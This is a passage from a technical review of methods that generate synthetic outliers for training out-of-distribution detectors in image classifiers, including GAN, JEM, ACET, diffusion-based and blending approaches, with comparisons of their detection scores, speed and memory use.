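In a follow-up, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). This network compresses an image of a known class into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. For MNIST, they compressed each 784-pixel digit into eight numbers. The images that the CVAE can rebuild form an eight-dimensional surface in pixel space, and they used it to make two types of outlier:

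- **Off the surface.** Take a training image and move it a random distance in a direction perpendicular to the surface. There are 776 such perpendicular directions at each point, and most of the change falls on background pixels.
- **On the surface, at its edge.** Choose a set of eight numbers on a shell that encloses 95% of the training images, and rebuild an image from it. This mostly changes the digit itself.

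Because the off-surface outliers start from random training images, they surround the data more evenly than the GAN's samples. With handwritten letters as the OOD images, the new method had an AUROC of 99.6% and an FPR95 of 1.6%, compared with 93.0% and 31.0% for JCL. The new method also used an extra class instead of the uniform target, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the outliers. The tests covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

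### Scaling up

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, compared detection methods on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and Places, with 434. They left out JCL and other recent generative methods because training them on datasets this large was unstable and had difficulty converging.

Since then, it has become possible to download a generator instead of training one. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) made outliers for ImageNet-100 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on 5 billion captioned web images.

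Training a GAN together with the classifier still works poorly. In the same paper, the GAN method had an AUROC of 66.98% on ImageNet-100, compared with 90.01% for an ordinary classifier with MSP. Accuracy on the known classes was 79.52%, compared with 87.64%. *BOOD* also reports a lower AUROC for the GAN on CIFAR-100, at 69.21% compared with 76.45% for MSP. Both papers propose rival methods and may not have tuned the GAN carefully, but the drop in accuracy suggests that the GAN's images interfered with learning the known classes.

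### Sampling from the classifier itself

Another way to avoid a separate generator is to draw images from the classifier. A joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the classifier's logits $z_k(x)$ to define how likely an image is:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The energy $E(x)$ is low for likely images and high for unlikely ones, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding 5 to every logit of an image leaves an ordinary classifier's class probabilities unchanged but makes the image 148 times as likely under this formula. JEM trains the network to use the overall level of the logits to model how likely an image is.

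To draw a sample, JEM starts from a random image and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy, adding fresh noise $\xi_t$ each time:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient moves the pixels towards an image that is more likely under the network, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending at the same few images. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a sample that takes 20 steps needs 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

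Training then lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the samples. Early on, the samples look little like the training data, so raising their energy resembles outlier training. As the model improves, the samples look more like the training images. If the two distributions matched exactly, the two effects would cancel on average and training would stop changing the energy.

Zhao and colleagues accurately describe the samples JEM is meant to produce as in-distribution, so JEM is not a pure outlier generator. A search for outliers has to move towards higher energy instead, or look for inputs outside the data to which the model wrongly gives confident labels.

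### Searching for confident mistakes

Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training (ACET) does the second. It is the stronger version of the method that Hein and colleagues proposed. In the simpler version, Confidence Enhancing Data Augmentation (CEDA), the classifier trains to be unsure about each outlier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that CEDA needs many samples to enforce low confidence everywhere outside the data. ACET instead looks for the most confident prediction in the neighbourhood of each outlier $z$ and penalises that:

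$$\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \log \max_k p_k(u)$$

The constraint keeps every pixel within a small amount $\epsilon$ of its value in $z$. The images that satisfy it form a "ball" around $z$. To search the ball, the method computes how each pixel affects the classifier's top probability, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. The method then trains the classifier to have low confidence on the final image.

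Gradient search finds errors that random changes miss because it can move a logit much further with changes of the same size. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, a logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image have equally large weights and each changes by $\epsilon$. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical total is about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the effect of one change. If each number changes in the worst direction, the total is 3,072 times the effect of one change, which is about 55 times the typical random total.

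Hein and colleagues trained ACET on adversarial noise and found far fewer overconfident predictions than with ordinary training. On MNIST, it was the only model they tested that gave very low confidence to a significant share of adversarial images made from real digits, although it had never trained on such images. ACET networks still became highly confident far from the data, but inputs had to be much farther from the origin than with ordinary training.

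Blending has no such search. It picks outliers without looking at the classifier, so low confidence on a blend does not rule out high confidence on a nearly identical image. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, measured how much this matters for several methods that train on outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, they scored each detector on ordinary SVHN images, then on the versions of those images that the detector found most familiar. In one test, only small pixel changes were allowed. In another, the search ran over new house numbers from StyleGAN2, a GAN that they had trained on SVHN. The AUROC was:

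| Detector | Ordinary images | Worst small pixel changes | Worst rotations, shifts and scalings | Worst GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| CEDA | 98.7% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 43.5% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 42.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| GOOD (2020) | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 51.5% |

Comparing CEDA with ACET shows the effect of the search most clearly, because ACET adds the search to CEDA's basic idea. The search raised the AUROC under small pixel changes by 21.5 points and lowered it on unaltered images by 2.1 points. When the OOD images were celebrity faces, the search raised the AUROC under attack from 87.8% to 95.2% without lowering it on unaltered faces. ATOM, a later method, combines adversarial training with a search for the most informative outliers in a large collection, and small pixel changes hardly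 reduced its accuracy.

ACET's protection doesn't extend far beyond the small ball it searches during training. On the worst GAN images, ACET did no better than CEDA, and both were below chance. These images are new house numbers with different shapes and colours, so they can lie well outside the ball.

GOOD (2020), short for Guaranteed Out-of-Distribution Detection, uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network as the pixels vary, and so limits the confidence anywhere in the ball. Its scores in the table are lower than ATOM's, but the two aren't equivalent. No attack within the ball can exceed a bound that GOOD has proved, whereas ATOM withstood one particular attack, which had access to the detector's scores but not its gradients, and a better attack might succeed.

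Yoon and colleagues didn't test LCVD, MIM or any other blending method. Like outlier exposure, those methods train on fixed outliers without a search, so they probably have a similar weakness to small pixel changes. This weakness matters most when someone is trying to deceive the detector, since a camera is unlikely to produce the worst combination of 3,072 small changes by accident.

### Outliers from pretrained diffusion models

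A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. To make a new image, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion also takes a text prompt. A separate network, CLIP's text encoder, converts the prompt into vectors called embeddings, which steer the noise removal.

Prompts alone are a poor way to request outliers, because nobody can list everything that a classifier might not know. Dream-OOD, the method of Du and colleagues, instead looks for unusual embeddings close to those of the training classes:

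1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the embedding of its class name. Image features and text embeddings then share one space.
2. Find training images whose features are far from their nearest neighbours, which suggests that they lie at the edge of the data.
3. Add Gaussian noise to those features several times and keep the result that is farthest from the training features.
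4. In the embedded prompt "A high-quality photo of a [class]", replace the class name's embedding with this vector and let Stable Diffusion produce the image.
5. Train the classifier together with a small network that uses its energy score to separate real training images from generated ones. This small network is the detector.

Only the image encoder, the classifier and the small detector need training. Stable Diffusion and its text encoder stay fixed.

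*BOOD* criticises the third step because an unlikely feature does not necessarily lie near a boundary between classes. It changes each training feature in small steps, along the gradient that raises the classification loss, until the classifier predicts a different class. Using the number of steps as a measure of distance to the boundary, BOOD keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest. It pushes these across the boundary and two steps beyond, then uses Stable Diffusion to turn them into images. For each training set, it made 100,000 images, 1,000 per class, in about 7.5 hours.

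On CIFAR-100, *BOOD* reached an AUROC of 97.42% by selecting features near the boundary and pushing them across it. When it pushed randomly chosen features across instead, the AUROC was 89.79%. When it selected features near the boundary but didn't push them across, the AUROC fell to 7.83%, far below chance. The detector probably learned to reject its own classes, because images made from unchanged training features still look like training images.

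Pushing a feature too far also causes trouble, because one that crosses from cat into dog may become an ordinary dog, which is another form of manifold intrusion. *BOOD* found that some images changed class as the number of extra steps grew, and that detection was best with two extra steps.

### Guiding the diffusion process

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *GOOD* that small changes to an embedding can change the picture unpredictably. Some results still look like training images, and others lose all connection with the class. Changing only the class embedding also limits the variety of the outliers, since it mostly alters what a picture shows and not its style or setting.

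Their method, Guided OOD, shares its short name with the 2020 method but offers no guarantee. It intervenes while Stable Diffusion removes the noise. The prompt names a known class, so the process starts close to the training data. At each step, the method estimates what the finished picture will look like, passes the estimate through an ordinary classifier and changes the picture to make it less familiar. It does this in two ways:

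- **Image-level guidance** raises the energy $E(x)$ from the JEM formula. JEM moves its samples down this gradient to reach likely images, and GOOD moves up it to leave them.
- **Feature-level guidance** increases the distance between the picture's features and their nearest neighbours in the training set.

Small steps produce near outliers and large steps produce far ones. Gao and colleagues combine 25 step-size settings and use 23,000 generated images in total. In images of hens, many of the changes affect the comb, feathers and claws, the parts the classifier relies on.

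The following scores are averages over four OOD datasets for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100:

| Method | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.08% | 90.01% | 80.15% | 76.45% |
| ReAct, no outliers | 41.17% | 91.64% | 77.46% | 78.86% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76% | 92.02% | 40.31% | 90.15% |
| BOOD | 35.37% | 92.44% | 10.67% | 97.42% |
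| GOOD (2025), energy score only | 30.82% | 92.81% | – | – |
| GOOD (2025), complete | 17.68% | 96.30% | 19.50% | 94.68% |

Outliers from diffusion models helped much more on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, outliers from Stable Diffusion raised the AUROC by more than ten points over ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values in an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-100, even with tens of thousands of generated images, Dream-OOD beat ReAct by only 0.4 points and BOOD by only 0.8.

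GOOD's much larger lead on ImageNet-100 comes mostly from how it scores images at test time. The complete method uses

$$w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat{E}(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\text{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})}$$

where $D(x)$ is the distance to the nearest training features, $\hat{E}(x)$ is the rescaled energy and $a$ is a positive constant. The weight $w$ depends on how far the distances in the whole test set, $q_{\text{test}}$, differ from those in a set of known ID images, $q_{\text{ID}}$. The detector therefore needs to see a collection of test images before it can score any of them. Dream-OOD and BOOD don't have this information, and neither does a system that must judge each image as it arrives.

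With the energy score alone, GOOD's AUROC was 0.4 points higher than BOOD's, and its FPR95 was 4.6 points lower. NCIS, another diffusion method in the same comparison, had a higher AUROC (93.32%) but also a higher FPR95 (33.89%). GOOD's outliers are thus about as useful as those of its competitors, and possibly somewhat better at the threshold that FPR95 measures. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues leave BOOD out of their table, although its published scores are better than theirs.

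The baseline figures for ImageNet-100 are identical to the second decimal in all three papers, so the later two evidently reused Du and colleagues' results. This keeps the comparison consistent, but any weakness in the original baselines carries over.

Close-up photographs of textures are hard for all three methods. FPR95 was 53.99% for Dream-OOD, 51.88% for BOOD and 19.51% for GOOD, compared with 8.98% for NPOS, which samples unlikely features without turning them into pictures. Gao and colleagues explain that textures are easy to separate by their features, but Stable Diffusion has trouble generating images with similar features. *BOOD* also notes that its method may do worse when the training images differ greatly from those used to train the diffusion model. This could be the case for medical scans or microscope images, though none of the three papers tests them.

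A generator can also do worse when its images are much larger than the dataset's. Stable Diffusion normally makes 512 × 512 pixel images, while CIFAR images are 32 × 32. When Gao and colleagues switched to a smaller diffusion model that makes 128 × 128 images, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 25.66% to 19.50%. They attribute this to a better fit with low-resolution images and less loss from resizing.

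None of these methods requires the user to supply outliers. Dream-OOD does need a generator trained on 5 billion web images, although Du and colleagues describe it as needing only the ID data and class names. Many of those images probably resemble the animals, scenes and objects in the OOD test sets, so the generator may add outside information that a blend of training images can't contain.

### Mixing class labels inside a diffusion model

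Blending and diffusion can also be combined without any outside images. Wahd (2024), in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trains a diffusion model on the ID data alone, with each image's class given as a list of zeros with a single 1. For a cat-or-dog problem, a cat is [1, 0] and a dog is [0, 1]. To make an outlier, Wahd adds the two lists and uses the model to generate an image from the result, [1, 1], a label absent from the training data.

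This method borrows from mixup, but it mixes only the labels, and the model generates a picture from the mixed label. Mixing airplanes and automobiles produces single objects with features of both, rather than two overlaid pictures. The mixed label is a sum rather than an average, so it is not a convex combination. An earlier method applied the same idea to a variational autoencoder.

Wahd trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without these outliers. With ordinary softmax training, the AUROC was:

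| OOD images | Without outliers | With mixed-label outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| SVHN | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 83.7% | 97.6% |
| Uniform noise | 92.3% | 98.5% |

The gains were largest on noise, even though the outliers are detailed pictures of objects. They were smallest on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the training data and where outliers between classes might seem most useful. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 96.98% to 96.54%.

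Wahd also tried five losses based on the angles between feature vectors. With one of them, scaled cosine similarity, the outliers raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 86.9% to 93.4%. They also raised classification accuracy from 92.28% to 96.78%, which suggests that the model without outliers had trained badly and that fixing this produced part of the detection gain. With three of the other four losses, the outliers slightly lowered the AUROC on at least one OOD dataset.

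A request for the mixed label "automobile plus truck" could well return an ordinary truck, since DMR's tests with StyleGAN-XL showed that blends inside a generator can still look like a known class. Wahd didn't compare the outliers with pixel blends of the same classes, so the results don't show whether the diffusion model was worth training.

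## Speed and memory

A classifier that trains on fresh synthetic outliers may need tens of thousands of them in every epoch. Zhao and colleagues measured the throughput of several methods, which is the number of outliers each produces per second. The first two columns below give their figures for CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. The last two are calculated from those figures and show how long each method needs to produce 50,000 small outliers, one for every CIFAR-10 training image, and to produce a new set of 50,000 in each of 200 epochs.

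| Method | Per second, 32 × 32 | Per second, 224 × 224 | 50,000 outliers, 32 × 32 | 200 such sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, two images | 500,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 s | 20 s |
| LCVD, ten images | 71,429 | 5,814 | 0.7 s | 2.3 min |
| Noise distortion (OE, POEM) | 29,412 | 612 | 1.7 s | 5.7 min |
| Rotation (CSI, SSD) | 12,500 | 3,533 | 4.0 s | 13 min |
| JCL | 1,577 | 382 | 32 s | 1.8 h |
| JEM | 158 | 56 | 316 s | 17.6 h |

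OE normally uses real outliers, as does POEM, a later method that looks for outliers near the boundary of the training data. For this comparison, both used training images distorted with noise instead. CSI and SSD learn from rotated training images. JCL takes its outliers from a GAN, and JEM uses gradient steps to sample images from the classifier.

For 32 × 32 images, LCVD was 45 times as fast as JCL and about 450 times as fast as JEM. For 224 × 224 images, it was 15 times as fast as JCL and about 100 times as fast as JEM. The larger images have 49 times as many pixels, but JCL's throughput fell only by a factor of four and LCVD's by a factor of 12. Small images probably left much of the hardware idle, especially when it ran the networks in JCL and JEM.

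### What the timings measure

The paper doesn't name the hardware, describe the timing procedure, or state whether the time for JCL includes training the GAN.

The small-image figures are consistent with timing 50,000 images to the nearest tenth of a second. Mixup's time would then be 0.1 seconds, rounded from anything between 0.05 and 0.15, so its true throughput could be anywhere from about 330,000 to 1,000,000 images per second. The sevenfold difference between mixup and LCVD could likewise be as small as fourfold or as large as 15-fold.

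For large images, mixup was 17 times as fast as LCVD, a bigger gap than the difference in data can explain. LCVD blends ten images and mixup blends two, so LCVD reads five times as many. Even if the program wrote every intermediate sum back to memory, LCVD would move only about nine times as much data as mixup. The rest of the gap must come from the implementation or the timing. A GPU accepts a command and finishes it later, and the timer may not have waited for it to finish, a common error that makes quick operations look even quicker.

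The result for noise distortion is stranger. Adding noise to an image takes one random number and one addition per pixel value, while averaging ten images takes ten reads and nine additions. Noise should therefore be at least about as fast as LCVD, yet it was less than half as fast on small images and almost ten times slower on large ones. Multiplying throughput by image size gives about 90 million pixel values per second at both sizes, which is plausible for one CPU core generating random numbers but far slower than a GPU. Mixup on large images would have had to move about 180 gigabytes per second if it stored pixels as 32-bit numbers, more than an ordinary desktop computer's main memory can deliver. The noise was probably generated on the CPU while the blending ran on a GPU, in which case the table is weak evidence of how fast the noise method can be.

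A count of multiplications suggests that the timing for JCL included GAN training. The generator that Lee and colleagues describe for 32 × 32 images has four layers and needs about 70 million multiplications to make one image. One forward pass through the ResNet18 usually used for CIFAR takes about 560 million. If JEM makes 20 steps per sample, each with a forward and a backward pass, it needs about 22 billion. A trained JCL generator should therefore be about 300 times as fast as JEM, but the measured ratio is ten.

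Updating the GAN takes much more computation than running it, because the generator learns from the classifier's response, so each update has to pass through the classifier. Counting the updates to both GAN networks, JCL needs about 2 billion multiplications per image, and the expected ratio falls to 11. This is only circumstantial evidence that the table's timings include those updates, since slow code could have produced the same ratio. If they do, the table fairly represents JCL's speed during training but greatly understates how fast a finished GAN could produce images.

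### From generation speed to training time

The classifier also has to learn from each outlier, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. This takes the same time whether the outlier came from a blend or a GAN. If an epoch contains $N$ ordinary images and $N$ outliers, its length is

$$T = \frac{2N}{t} + \frac{N}{g}$$

where $t$ is the number of images the classifier can train on per second and $g$ is the throughput of the outlier method.

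The throughput table gives a rough estimate of $t$ for the ResNet18 on the same hardware. At 20 steps per sample, generating JEM's 158 small images per second requires 3,160 forward and backward passes, and generating its 56 large images per second requires 1,120. Ordinary training takes slightly longer per image because it also computes gradients for the weights, so the calculation below assumes 3,000 small or 1,000 large images per second. Each epoch has 50,000 ordinary images and 50,000 outliers.

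| Method | Epoch, 32 × 32 | Share spent on generation | Epoch, 224 × 224 | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 33.4 s | 0.3% | 100.5 s | 0.5% |
| LCVD | 34.0 s | 2% | 109 s | 8% |
| Noise distortion | 35.0 s | 5% | 182 s | 45% |
| Rotation | 37.3 s | 11% | 114 s | 12% |
| JCL | 65 s | 49% | 231 s | 57% |
| JEM | 350 s | 90% | 993 s | 90% |

Mixup makes small outlier images seven times as fast as LCVD, but this shortens a training epoch by only 2%. For large images, Mixup is 17 times as fast, and the epoch is about 7% shorter. Even that difference disappears if the CPU prepares the next batch of blends while the GPU trains on the current one. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose two-image blends over ten-image blends.

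Generation takes more than half of the epoch when $g$ is below $t/2$, which is 1,500 images per second for small images and 500 for large ones. JEM is far below both limits. JCL is almost exactly at the limit for small images and somewhat below it for large ones. LCVD generates small images 45 times as fast as JCL, but training with JCL takes only 1.9 times as long as training with LCVD.

The choice of blend would matter more for training time with a faster classifier. If blending speed stayed the same, an epoch with LCVD would take 10% longer than one with mixup once the classifier trained on about 17,000 small images or 1,240 large ones per second. But a faster GPU would probably speed up the blending too.

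Total generation time also depends on the number of epochs. MIM fine-tunes a finished classifier for one epoch, so it needs only one set of outliers. At LCVD's speed, generating 50,000 small images would take less than a second. Even JEM would need only about five minutes for one set if its network were already trained. The times in the first table reach hours only when training repeats the generation hundreds of times.

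Timings of complete training runs provide a partial check on these estimates. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives approximate times for ImageNet-100 on RTX 2080 Ti GPUs:

| Training | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 8.2 h |
| VOS, unlikely features | 8.2 h |
| NPOS, unlikely features | 8.4 h |
| GAN | 13.4 h |
| Dream-OOD, all stages | 26.8 h |

The GAN lengthened training by 63%. The effect estimated above for large images is much larger, with an epoch taking 50 seconds without outliers and 231 seconds with JCL. The GAN in this run may have made smaller images or fewer of them per batch. Throughput measured in one implementation can be a poor guide to how long training will take in another. This comparison did not include any blending method.

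VOS and NPOS added almost nothing because their outliers are feature vectors, which enter the network near its end and skip nearly all of the forward and backward pass. Feature vectors are also much smaller than images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which searches for outliers along selected directions in feature space, uses a network with 128 features per image, compared with the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour picture. The search tries 15 distances along each direction, and the directions need recalculating only once per epoch. However, VOS was by far the slowest method in tests by Liu and colleagues, which used much longer feature vectors.

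### Memory for blends and for a GAN

Zhao and colleagues attribute mixup's speed to working "without allocating extra memory". This isn't literally true when the blends serve as outliers. The classifier also needs the original images for its ordinary training, so the blends can't overwrite them and need their own memory.

The amount is small. A 32 × 32 colour image stored as 32-bit numbers takes 12 kilobytes, and a 224 × 224 image takes 0.6 megabytes. LCVD trains on 64 outliers at a time if it uses batches of 128. The memory for blending then depends on how the program handles the source images:

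| Stored during blending | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 finished blends | 0.8 MB | 39 MB |
| Blends plus one reordered copy of the batch | 1.6 MB | 77 MB |
| Blends plus ten source images for each | 8.7 MB | 424 MB |

The second row is for the running total in the earlier pseudocode, which needs only one reordered batch at a time, so memory use doesn't grow with $M$. Mixup needs the same amount, since it also combines the batch with one reordered copy. Both figures apply when the program does the arithmetic in place, but a one-line formula often creates a few more temporary copies.

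The last row applies if the program collects all ten source images before averaging them. The memory this uses is harmless for small images but noticeable for large ones, at 424 megabytes. If LCVD was implemented this way, the extra memory traffic could also explain part of its 17-fold gap to mixup.

Drawing the source images from the current batch also avoids reading them from disk. LCVD made 5,814 blends per second from ten images each, so it used about 58,000 source images per second. An ordinary computer could not decode image files nearly that fast, so the timed images were almost certainly in memory already. A program that opened ten files for every outlier would run far below the speed in the table.

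JCL has to keep a generator and a discriminator in memory throughout training. With a random vector of 100 numbers as input, the networks that Lee and colleagues describe for 32 × 32 images have about 6 million weights between them. Each weight needs four numbers:

- the weight itself
- its gradient, which shows how to change it
- two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares, which the Adam optimiser uses to set the size of the update

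At four bytes per number, this comes to 97 megabytes. The GAN also has to store its layer outputs until the backward pass is complete, which takes at least another 60 megabytes for a batch of 128.

That is about 100 times what blending needs for small images, but it is small compared with what the classifier needs. For the same batch, the outputs of the ResNet18's convolutional layers alone take about 315 megabytes, and its weights, gradients and optimiser data take about 134 megabytes more. A GAN of this size fits on any GPU that can comfortably train the classifier. A generator for larger images needs more memory because it has more layers and larger layer outputs.

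JEM doesn't need a second network. Each gradient step requires the classifier's layer outputs, but the program can discard them after the step, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Running the outliers through the classifier may affect memory use the most, however the outliers are made. LCVD replaces half of each batch with outliers, so the total number of images stays the same. A method that instead adds 128 outliers to 128 ordinary images and processes them together would double the memory needed for the classifier's layer outputs, adding at least 315 megabytes for the ResNet18. On small images, this is many times the memory that blending itself needs.

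### Making outliers once and storing them

Diffusion models are too slow to produce new outliers during training, so Dream-OOD and BOOD generate a fixed set beforehand. *BOOD* divides the time for each method as follows:

| Stage | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Train the image encoder | 0.61 h | 0.62 h |
| Make outlying features | 0.05 h | 0.1 h |
| Generate 100,000 images | 7.5 h | 7.5 h |
| Train the classifier and detector | 8.5 h | 8.5 h |
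| Total | 16.66 h | 16.72 h |

BOOD's search for the class boundary adds only about three minutes. Generating the images takes nearly half of the total time, an average of 0.27 seconds per image.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* reports longer times for Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100: 8.2 hours for the encoder, 10.1 for the images and 8.5 for the final training. The reason for the difference is unclear because the *BOOD* paper doesn't specify the hardware or dataset for its timings. A smaller dataset such as CIFAR-100 would explain its much shorter encoder training, but not why the final training took equally long.

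The choice of diffusion model can change the cost by a factor of 100. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) used such models to produce additional training images of known classes, and reports time and memory for four of them. EDM made CIFAR-10 images on an A4500 GPU, and the others made ImageNet images on an A6000. The third column extends the times to 100,000 images on one GPU:

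| Model | Time per image | 100,000 images | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 0.06 s | 1.7 h | 4.0 GB |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1.0 s | 28 h | 3.9 GB |
| DiT | 3.5 s | 97 h | 9.0 GB |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 7.0 s | 194 h | 21.8 GB |

EDM processed 100 images at a time and the other three processed one, so larger batches might have made the others faster. Even with its larger batches, EDM produced only 17 small images per second, about 4,000 times fewer than LCVD's blends. Stable Diffusion 2 took one second per image, almost four times as long as the older version of Stable Diffusion in BOOD's timings, which suggests that *BOOD* used larger batches or several GPUs.

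A stored set looks better when the alternative is a generator that runs throughout training. In the 7.5 hours that BOOD needs for its 100,000 images, the methods in the throughput table could produce the following numbers of 224 × 224 outliers:

| Method | Outliers in 7.5 hours | Epochs with 100,000 fresh outliers each |
|---|---|---|
| LCVD | 157 million | 1,570 |
| JCL | 10.3 million | 103 |
| JEM | 1.5 million | 15 |

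The stored set therefore takes no more total time than JEM's samples once training reaches 15 epochs, or than JCL's once it reaches about 100. Matching LCVD would take 1,570 epochs, far more than any training run described here. These numbers are rough because they combine timings from different and unspecified hardware.

If ten classifiers for the same classes train on one stored set of diffusion outliers, each accounts for only 45 minutes of generation. The diffusion model doesn't have to be in memory during training, so even a 22-gigabyte generator could run beforehand on another machine. The drawback is that the classifier sees the same outliers in every epoch. Over 100 epochs of 100,000 outliers, LCVD would provide 10 million different blends, while a diffusion set would show the same 100,000 images 100 times. The timing comparisons don't test whether this repetition makes the outliers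 less useful.

Storage is a smaller concern. *BOOD* reports 11.7 gigabytes for its CIFAR-100 outliers, but most of that is avoidable if the files hold full-size pictures from Stable Diffusion, because the classifier needs only 32 × 32 pixels. At one byte per colour value, 100,000 uncompressed images of that size take 0.3 gigabytes. Dream-OOD also stored 2.9 gigabytes of outlying features, whereas BOOD needed 7 megabytes.

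Generating fewer images also saves time. The 23,000 images that Gao and colleagues use would take about 1.7 hours to generate at BOOD's speed. But their guidance makes each image slower to produce, because one of the two gradients it needs at every step must pass back through the diffusion model.

Research on industrial inspection faces a similar choice between spending time on training a generator and spending it on producing images. *DPA* (2026) compares methods for making pictures of defective products. Each had to produce 2,000 images for every product in MVTec-AD, a standard collection of inspection photographs:

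| Method | Training | Generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAEM | – | 0.25 h | 0.25 h |
| AnoGen | 30.5 h | 12.7 h | 43.2 h |
| DPA | 70.9 h | 5.5 h | 76.4 h |
| TF-IDG | – | 124 h | 124 h |
| AnomalyDiffusion | 153.7 h | 51.7 h | 205.4 h |
| AnomalyAny | – | 291.5 h | 291.5 h |

DRAEM was by far the fastest method. It blends patches of unrelated texture into photographs of intact products without using a generative network, which makes it the closest counterpart to mixing. AnomalyAny had the longest total time, even though it needs no training.

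AnoGen was faster overall than DPA for this number of images, although its images are 256 × 256 pixels and DPA's are 512 × 512. DPA takes 40 hours longer to train but generates images more than twice as fast. If generation time grows in proportion to the number of images, DPA would be faster overall above about 11,000 images per product.

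## How well each kind of outlier improves detection

In the detection test by Zhao and colleagues, Mixup lowered the average AUROC on two of three training sets, while LCVD's ten-image averages raised it on all three. Mixup was, however, the fastest method in their speed test.

### LCVD compared with mixup, a GAN and JEM

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, SVHN or Mini-ImageNet and tested it on eight OOD datasets: CIFAR-100, one dataset each of birds, dogs, pets, flowers and textures, and two of everyday objects and scenes (Caltech256 and COCO). The table gives the average AUROC over the eight. The first row is the ordinary classifier with MSP, and the other rows each average five runs.

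| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated network | 78.7% | 92.7% | 75.1% |
| Mixup | 76.5% | 92.9% | 74.7% |
| JCL (GAN) | 78.1% | 93.1% | 73.1% |
| JEM (samples from the classifier) | 74.3% | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| OE with noise-distorted images | 78.1% | 92.1% | 73.0% |
| POEM with noise-distorted images | 79.5% | 94.5% | 74.6% |
| CSI (rotated images) | 79.2% | 93.9% | 76.2% |
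| SSD (rotated images) | 80.2% | 94.4% | 76.8% |
| LCVD | 82.4% | 95.8% | 78.6% |

Mixup and the two generative methods, JCL and JEM, gained at most one point over the untreated network on SVHN and did worse than it on the other two training sets. The extra computation for JCL and JEM therefore produced no consistent improvement here. LCVD gained between 3.1 and 3.7 points on each of the three training sets. Mixup gives two-image blends soft labels and treats them as valid training images, so its result doesn't show that such blends make poor outliers.

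The paper reports average relative improvements of 5.72%, 2.45% and 5.42% over the seven competing methods. LCVD leads their average by 4.4, 2.3 and 4.0 AUROC points, and the best of them by 2.2, 1.3 and 1.8.

LCVD's advantage is also smaller at a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10 its FPR95 was 65.1%, almost the same as mixup's 65.3%, so both networks accepted about two thirds of the OOD images. The gap was much wider on Mini-ImageNet, where LCVD's FPR95 was 70.7% and mixup's was 85.4%.

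The JEM results may contain a copying error. JEM's scores for CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet are identical on three of the five metrics, including an FPR95 of 72.2%, and differ by only 0.1 on a fourth. Two training sets with different image sizes are unlikely to match this closely by chance.

### Changing the score instead of the network

Zhao and colleagues also scored the untreated and fine-tuned networks with five other detectors. One of them, GradNorm, uses the size of the gradient that an image produces in the network's weights. The average AUROC before and after fine-tuning with LCVD was:

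| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.7% → 82.4% | 92.7% → 95.8% | 75.1% → 78.6% |
| ODIN | 79.5% → 84.6% | 92.9% → 95.9% | 75.4% → 81.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.9% → 82.5% | 94.5% → 97.2% | 73.1% → 76.6% |
| Energy score | 77.8% → 82.5% | 91.2% → 95.5% | 74.2% → 77.4% |
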